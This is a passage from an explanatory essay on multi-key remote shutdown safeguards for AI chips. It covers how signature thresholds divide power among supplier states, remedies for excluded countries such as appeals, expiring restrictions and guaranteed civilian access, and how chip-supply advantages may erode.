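| Signatures needed | Who can stop the chips | Who can keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | Any one holder | Only all three together |
| Two of three | Any two holders | Any two holders |
| One of three | Only all three together | Any one holder |

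If all three holders must approve, any one of them can stop the chips, but none can permit their use alone. If two approvals are enough, any two holders who agree can overrule the third, so no holder can stop the chips alone.

The rule also affects how often the chips would stop by accident. Suppose each of the three holders has an independent 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week. If the chips need all three signatures, they have a 21% chance of running for a full year without interruption (0.99¹⁵⁶). If they need two, the chance is over 98%. A hospital that relies on the chips would much prefer the second rule, but someone who feared that two governments would ignore a real danger might prefer the first.

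Sastry and colleagues saw this ambiguity in their own version, which would require several parties to approve a large training run. It can be seen as spreading power, because nobody can start a dangerous run alone, or as giving great power to everyone with a veto, who could also block useful research. The parties would also need to know enough about each run to judge it, and that information might be commercially or militarily sensitive.

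Suppose the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan hold the three keys. Raising the number of required signatures from one to three changes how these supplier states share power with each other. Kenya cannot stop the chips or keep them running under any row of the table, so its Banzhaf index is always zero.

If Kenya were given the Taiwanese key and the chips needed all three signatures to run, Kenya could stop them everywhere, but it could not keep its own data centre running if Washington refused to sign. If the chips needed only two signatures, Kenya would decide the result whenever the Americans and the Dutch disagreed, but they could overrule it whenever they agreed.

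A country that fears being cut off needs the power to permit chips to run. Outside states would have this power without any supplier's help only if they together held enough keys to provide the required signatures. If there were five keys and three signatures were required, they would need three keys. The suppliers could then never stop the chips on their own, even if they believed an AI system was about to cause a disaster. They would probably reject this arrangement, and while they alone make the chips, they could refuse to build it into them.

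### Remedies and the emergency objection

Outside states could gain some protection without holding a majority of the keys. Several remedies are possible, and they would do different things:

- **Seats for outside states.** Ansari discusses a proposal for chips that need approval from all or a majority of a defined group of governments. Outside states could rotate through some of the places, though nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.
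- **Published criteria.** Members could agree in advance which training runs are dangerous and what evidence would justify a shutdown. A refused country could then show that it had met the standard.
- **Appeal.** A panel independent of the key holders could hear complaints and order them to restore access.
- **Expiry dates.** Restrictions could lapse unless the members renewed them.
- **Guaranteed civilian access.** Members could promise every country enough compute for hospitals, public services and research, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology.

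In Buterin's design, permission expires unless the council renews it, so a divided council shuts the buyer down. If restrictions expired by default instead, the same deadlock would leave the buyer free.

The main objection to these remedies is that each would slow governments down in an emergency, when they might have very little time to act. If 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, a cluster of 100,000 could reach it in about three hours. An international panel could not hear an appeal before the training finished. Criteria written in advance might also fail to cover a new kind of danger, and a guarantee of civilian access could protect a laboratory that was only pretending to do medical research.

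Extra key holders would not always slow a shutdown, however. If the chips needed every key holder's signature to keep running, adding a Kenyan key would make them easier to stop, because one more government could stop them by refusing to sign, though restarting them would take longer. The objection is more convincing for measures that need agreement before anyone can act, such as sanctions or the draft treaty's surprise inspections.

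Governments could also act first and hear the appeal later. Scher and colleagues propose a similar approach to rule changes. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change a training limit, the permitted size of a chip cluster or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Outside states could ask for the same 30-day limit on shutdowns, with a panel hearing from the affected country during that time. The process would then delay an extension of the emergency measure, but not its start. A wrongly targeted country could still be without its chips for up to a month, so essential civilian systems would need a protected reserve. Members would also have to stop the authorities from declaring the same emergency again every 30 days.

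Published criteria and guaranteed access would cause little delay if governments agreed on them beforehand. Enforcement would be harder. If a panel ruled for Kenya but the United States or Taiwan still refused to deliver the next generation of chips, Kenya's existing chips would soon be outdated.

### What happens when more countries can make chips

All these designs depend on persuading or compelling a few companies to build the safeguard into their chips, or on governments tracking the few places the chips come from. Ansari concluded in April 2026 that these methods could stop working within about a decade. The manufacturing advantage that makes such rules enforceable has eroded by about 2032 in his pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in his optimistic one.

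If companies had started work in mid-2026, the development and deployment times Ansari cites would have made the hardest safeguards widespread between late 2031 and mid-2034. They might arrive just before the advantage ended or two years after. These dates are rough because Ansari based them on other people's estimates and his own judgement, and he had no way to measure when the advantage would end.

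One reason to expect erosion is that new manufacturers, above all in China, could sell chips without the safeguard. Another is that developers are learning to train models across many smaller sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way over ordinary internet connections. These were far smaller than the leading models, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to match them.

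Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need only a twenty-seventh as much after three years, and the treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues would therefore have the treaty restrict research on AI algorithms as well as chips, with interviews of researchers and penalties for breaking the ban.

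A wider chip supply would give outside states somewhere else to buy, which the remedies above can only partly provide. If a new manufacturer sold Kenya chips without a remote switch, the existing suppliers could no longer make Kenya accept a switch as a condition of getting chips. But a reckless developer could buy the same chips, so the competition would weaken the safeguard along with the suppliers' club, unless the new manufacturer's government joined the club.

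The suppliers would then have a safety argument for keeping new manufacturers out. The draft treaty already contains a version of this argument, since it would deny the relevant factories to countries outside the agreement. This restriction might be justified if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, but it would also protect the market position of TSMC and ASML. A country that wanted its own chip industry would have reason to suspect that safety was not the only motive.
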